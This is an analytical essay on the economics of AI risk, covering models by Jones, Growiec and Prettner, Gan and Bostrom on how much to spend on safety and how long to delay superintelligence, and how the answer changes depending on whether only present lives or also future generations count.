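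Companies, like governments that wait for each other to act, have a reason to spend too little on safety, because everybody shares the benefit. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI and using the revenue for safety research. Voluntary commitments have been uneven. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to four years of research on aligning superintelligence. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the accord reserves no computing power for safety research.

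### Whether more money would help

Researchers probably could not use $310 billion a year soon. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. Even if the field has since grown tenfold, $310 billion would come to nearly $80 million a person. It would also exceed all US private investment in AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion. Such rapid growth in the budget would probably pay for many weak projects. Companies would also have an incentive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, and an auditor would struggle to catch them, since even Anthropic's own 6% figure relies on best-effort labels.

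Some of the money could go to things other than researchers, such as computing power for large experiments, and equipment and buildings to protect against stolen models or engineered viruses. The spending could also take the form of lost output, like most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in the Covid-19 pandemic. If a country required companies to develop AI more slowly and its economy was 1% smaller as a result, that loss would count as spending in Jones's sense, and nobody would have to find projects for it. Jones lists slowing down, and concentrating on narrow systems for purposes such as medical research, among the possible strategies. But Lashkari's objection applies here, because counting lost output this way treats safety spending and slower progress as the same thing.

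An official can decide whether to spend the next few billion dollars without settling whether $310 billion is too much. Spending is near $3 billion, so a government could increase it greatly and still stop well before researchers ran out of useful work. Whether it should do so depends on what the next grants would achieve, and a model fitted to the effect of spending a whole year's GDP gives little guidance on that.

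### Later models

In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate the share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to have an AI boom without the danger. If the danger is a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the answer is 87.5%. They assume that the economy grows by 30% a year, that people discount later wellbeing by 3% a year, and that μ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value, is 1. The calculation has four steps:

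1. With μ at 1, wellbeing is the natural logarithm of consumption, and death counts as zero. The published results imply that people start at about 10.8.
2. Growth adds 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10 to the discounted average, which makes 20.8.
3. A 10% chance of losing all of this is a loss of 2.08.
4. Giving up a share w of consumption every year is a loss of −ln(1 − w), which equals 2.08 when w is 87.5%.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, people would give up at least 10% of consumption to eliminate even a 1% risk of immediate extinction and another 1% risk 50 years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society underinvests in AI safety on a colossal scale. But their percentages are the most that people would pay to remove the danger completely. Unlike Jones's model, theirs has no term for how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, so their conclusion follows only if more spending would lower it.

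They also ask how large a risk of immediate extinction would be worth accepting for the boom. On the same growth and discounting assumptions, the answer is 45% if μ is 1 but only 0.28% if μ is 1.5, because at the higher value a boom adds little to lives that are already comfortable. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% by mistake.) The 0.28% also depends on the level of consumption at which they assume life is no better than death. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. If the ratio were 100, the acceptable risk would rise to about 6%, a much larger proportional change than the fall in willingness to pay from 87.5% to 77%.

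Gan's model, from November 2026, addresses the overlap between safety and slower progress. An AI company divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and paying customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe without taking too much service from customers or delaying AI by more than a year. The company starts with 5% of its computing power on safety. In one case, the regulator takes more computing power from customers and puts much of it into safety early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive while AI is advancing towards superhuman ability. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with.

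These figures depend on a forecasting group's judgement that a much more cautious approach would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that approach as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's estimate, so the model assumes that safety research works this well and isn't evidence that it does. Returns to safety research also diminish quickly in the model, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only about a fifth.

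Gan mainly asks who should give up computing power for extra safety work. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers sacrifices less value if they could use most of the computing power that becomes free once the research is finished. But a company that already puts a large share of its computing power into capability research can cut that research with little delay to better models. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that the computing power should come from capability research.

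Some safety research also makes models more capable. A regulator who fixes the shares without knowing whether this will happen can end up with a risk about six percentage points higher than a well-informed regulator would. If safety research has no such side effect, not knowing how productive it is adds less than 0.3 points to the risk. In Gan's model, then, finding out which safety projects also speed up AI is more valuable than finding out exactly how productive safety research is.

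## When counting only present lives favours faster AI development

Anyone who counts only present lives has to include what people alive today would gain from AI as well as what they would lose in a catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, slowing its development would also result in deaths. Concern for present lives, which supports spending on AI safety, can then also be a reason to oppose a long pause.

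### Faster growth against a one-time risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for an economic boom. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version, in which consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. Using AI also brings a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. Society either accepts AI now or refuses it forever. Jones values a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year, which fits a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million.

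The answer depends mostly on μ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With μ at 2, the calculation runs:

1. A person's wellbeing in a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level and death counts as zero. Wellbeing is 6 now and can never reach 7, however rich people become.
2. One percent of people die each year, and Jones discounts at a further 1%, so each year counts 2% less than the one before. A constant 7 a year adds up to 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350.
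3. The 1/c part shrinks as people get richer. It adds up to 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it.
4. The totals are 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of survival is at least 325 ÷ 341.7, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

Jones repeats this for other values of μ, for AI that also halves the death rate, and for an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite at once:

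| μ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When μ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit, so a long boom is worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. Few people would risk much if μ were 2, because even infinite wealth would then raise wellbeing only from 6 to 7. Policy work commonly uses values between 1 and 2. At the British review's value of 1.25, the formula gives a cut-off of about a 17% risk of extinction for 10% growth alone.

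In a simpler version, AI carries a risk of extinction each year it runs. Society should keep it running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. If μ is 1, society reaches it after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the total risk is 33%. If μ is 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, but a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption, so society should never start.

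Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. The model is more useful for showing that two people who agree about the danger can disagree completely about what to do, because one of them thinks extra money keeps benefiting people for longer as they get richer.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% when μ is 2. Extra money does less and less for a rich person, but an extra year of life doesn't lose value this way. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because a person can die of either.

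In his example, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. After discounting at 1% a year, a life of constant quality counts for 50 years before the change (1 ÷ 0.02) and about 67 after it (1 ÷ 0.015). Three-quarters of 67 is about 50, so a person would accept a 25% risk of immediate death in exchange for the longer life, even if AI made nobody richer.

Jones's planner also counts people born later. But the cut-offs depend only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, so a planner who ignored future births and discounted at 1% would get the same cut-offs. Someone who counts only present lives could therefore accept a risk of more than one in four if she believed that AI would halve the death rate and that the only alternative was to refuse it forever.

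The second condition is doubtful. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has made AI less dangerous. Tom Houlden adds that option in an extension of Jones's model written for effective altruists. He assumes AI would bring growth of 30% a year and considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause reduces total welfare in most of his cases because it delays that growth. In the best case it raises welfare by about 3%. Houlden's version leaves out gains in lifespan, which would make a delay worse for people alive now.

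### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and starts from two assumptions. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it now instead of never then raises life expectancy if:

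(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The more realistic question is when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, which gives 40 years), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and r is how fast safety work lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 10.5%, and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. The best waits are:

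| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is great and safety work makes slow but steady progress. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the safety work, so a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk falls only slightly.

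Discounting, which usually counts against protecting the future, favours caution here because the extra centuries of life are far away, while death in a catastrophe would come soon. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from nothing to 29 years.

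In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop AI quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AI would normally be five years away and the starting risk is 20%. If people could choose the pace, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

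He also warns that a pause could go wrong. Development might move to secret or military programmes, computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The short waits depend heavily on two assumptions, the death rate and how far AI extends life. A death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the near future, since about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The average person has about 40 years left, but that doesn't mean one person in 40 dies every year, because death rates are low now and rise as people age. With a rate close to the real one, the formula gives a wait of roughly ten years instead of 8 months for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The wait is also about 11 years if the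 death rate stays at 2.5% but AI extends the average remaining life to only 60 years. So the case for haste needs both a very large medical benefit and a death rate that overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

### Replies to Bostrom

Several critics object that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the researcher Jan Kulveit says people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed. He leaves the desire for the world not to end to a separate analysis, which he has not written. This omission is serious if, as Posner and Sunstein argue, living people's moral commitments should be counted.

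Another participant in the same discussion reran the basic model to see how much this matters. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Old people would bear more of the sacrifice because they would be the most likely to die during those 11 years. Nobody has shown that people would accept it, but the result does show that Bostrom's short waits depend on giving the future no weight.

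Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, thinks that indifference to humanity's survival should not guide public decisions. He argues that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also expects almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life.

Bostrom replies that governments follow no consistent moral view, but that their behaviour is "less badly approximated" by the aim of serving existing citizens than by the aim of serving all possible future people equally. He says they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for people alive now, leave debts to later generations, and care relatively little about living people in other countries.

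This is a fair description of governments, but Bostrom compares only two extremes. US agencies fall somewhere between them because they count unborn citizens at a discount. Habryka's example suggests that politicians would also consider extinction worse than the deaths it caused, though it does not show how much they would pay to prevent it.

Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of people who die. Suppose a policy would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. The simplest model treats this as exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the policy monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble worse, because 3% of humanity could rebuild. Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only when life expectancy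 rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Jones notes the same weakness in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

Other participants question whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research or narrower AI systems might slow ageing with far less danger. Bostrom agrees that such an alternative would justify a longer wait. He writes that launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%. He doubts that such a breakthrough would come quickly, because new treatments need long trials. He models the pace of safety work in great detail but does not estimate how likely the breakthrough is.

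The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Some participants fear that the people who control a superintelligence could hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which would make a life of 1,400 years a harm. Others doubt that the treatments would reach the whole population. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he has a reason for caution even if only present lives count.

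### Where the two arguments part

Someone who cares mainly about future generations can use almost the same formula as Bostrom. For them, the harm from waiting is that something else might destroy humanity before a safe superintelligence can help prevent it, rather than that individuals die, since others will be born. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the danger of deploying AGI, and concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should.

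Ord's estimates make it possible to compare the waits, because they imply an existential risk of about 0.08% a year from everything except AI. The table replaces Bostrom's 2.5% death rate with this figure and assumes that a successful launch would end the other dangers. Safety work lowers the AI risk by 10% a year in every row:

| Starting risk from AI | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for the long-run future |
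|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 3 years |
| 5% | None | 18 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 31 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 45 years |

If humanity could last 500 million years, a 31-year delay would use up about one part in 16 million of that time. But at today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during the delay. With a more realistic death rate, the wait that best serves present people at a 20% risk is about ten years, so the gap is narrower than in the table but still about two decades.

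Counting future generations doesn't always favour a long delay. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers brought a 1% chance of extinction each year, the 31-year wait would shrink to about eight years. The argument for delay also depends on being able to build AI later. When Jones gives the future much more weight but keeps the choice between AI now and never, his planner would accept a risk of up to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would otherwise miss out on longer lives. If humanity can build the same AI later and more safely, later generations get those longer lives anyway.

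Both arguments support measures that cut the risk without slowing AI down, such as research on controlling powerful systems, better security against theft, and tests before release. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and better research cuts it by 50% a year instead of 10%. In Bostrom's basic model, life expectancy for people alive today then rises from about 910 years to 1,230. For a planner who waits as long as concern for future generations requires, humanity's chance of surviving until a successful launch rises from 96% to 99%. Both arguments can also support a short pause once a dangerous system exists, when a few months of testing may remove a lot of risk.

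They disagree about a decades-long pause and about policies that slow AI for other reasons. Bostrom mentions limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Shulman and Thornley's claim that cost-benefit policy would be nearly as safe as longtermist policy is therefore easier to defend for their own package, which contains no long delay, than for AI policy in general.

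### What this means for advocates

Some people care most about future generations but argue from present lives because officials accept that argument more easily. They can do this honestly when they ask for safety research, since protecting present lives is a good reason to fund it. But if they later ask for a 30-year moratorium, an opponent could accept that only present lives count and reply that the moratorium would deny more than a billion people treatment that might have saved them.

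Advocates of a long pause can still appeal to present lives if they argue that the danger is extremely high or that AI is unlikely to extend life much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right, and safety work can reduce the danger at all, people alive today should wait for years. But someone who puts the risk at 5% cannot use Bostrom's basic model to justify a long pause. She would also have to appeal to the interests of people who do not yet exist, and ask how much living citizens would give up for them.

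An agency will overstate the case for delaying AI if it counts speculative deaths from AI but not speculative cures, and understate it if it counts only the cures. There is no past data on either effect, so a break-even analysis of a pause should include both how much the pause must lower the risk and how many deaths AI might have prevented in the meantime. At today's death rate, if AI could stop all deaths from the day of its launch, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it would lose. If AI could prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a cut of 0.08 points would be enough.

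Faster safety research also reduces the conflict over delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for present people and the best delay for the long-run future differ by 31 years, but the gap shrinks to five years if the risk falls by 50% a year.
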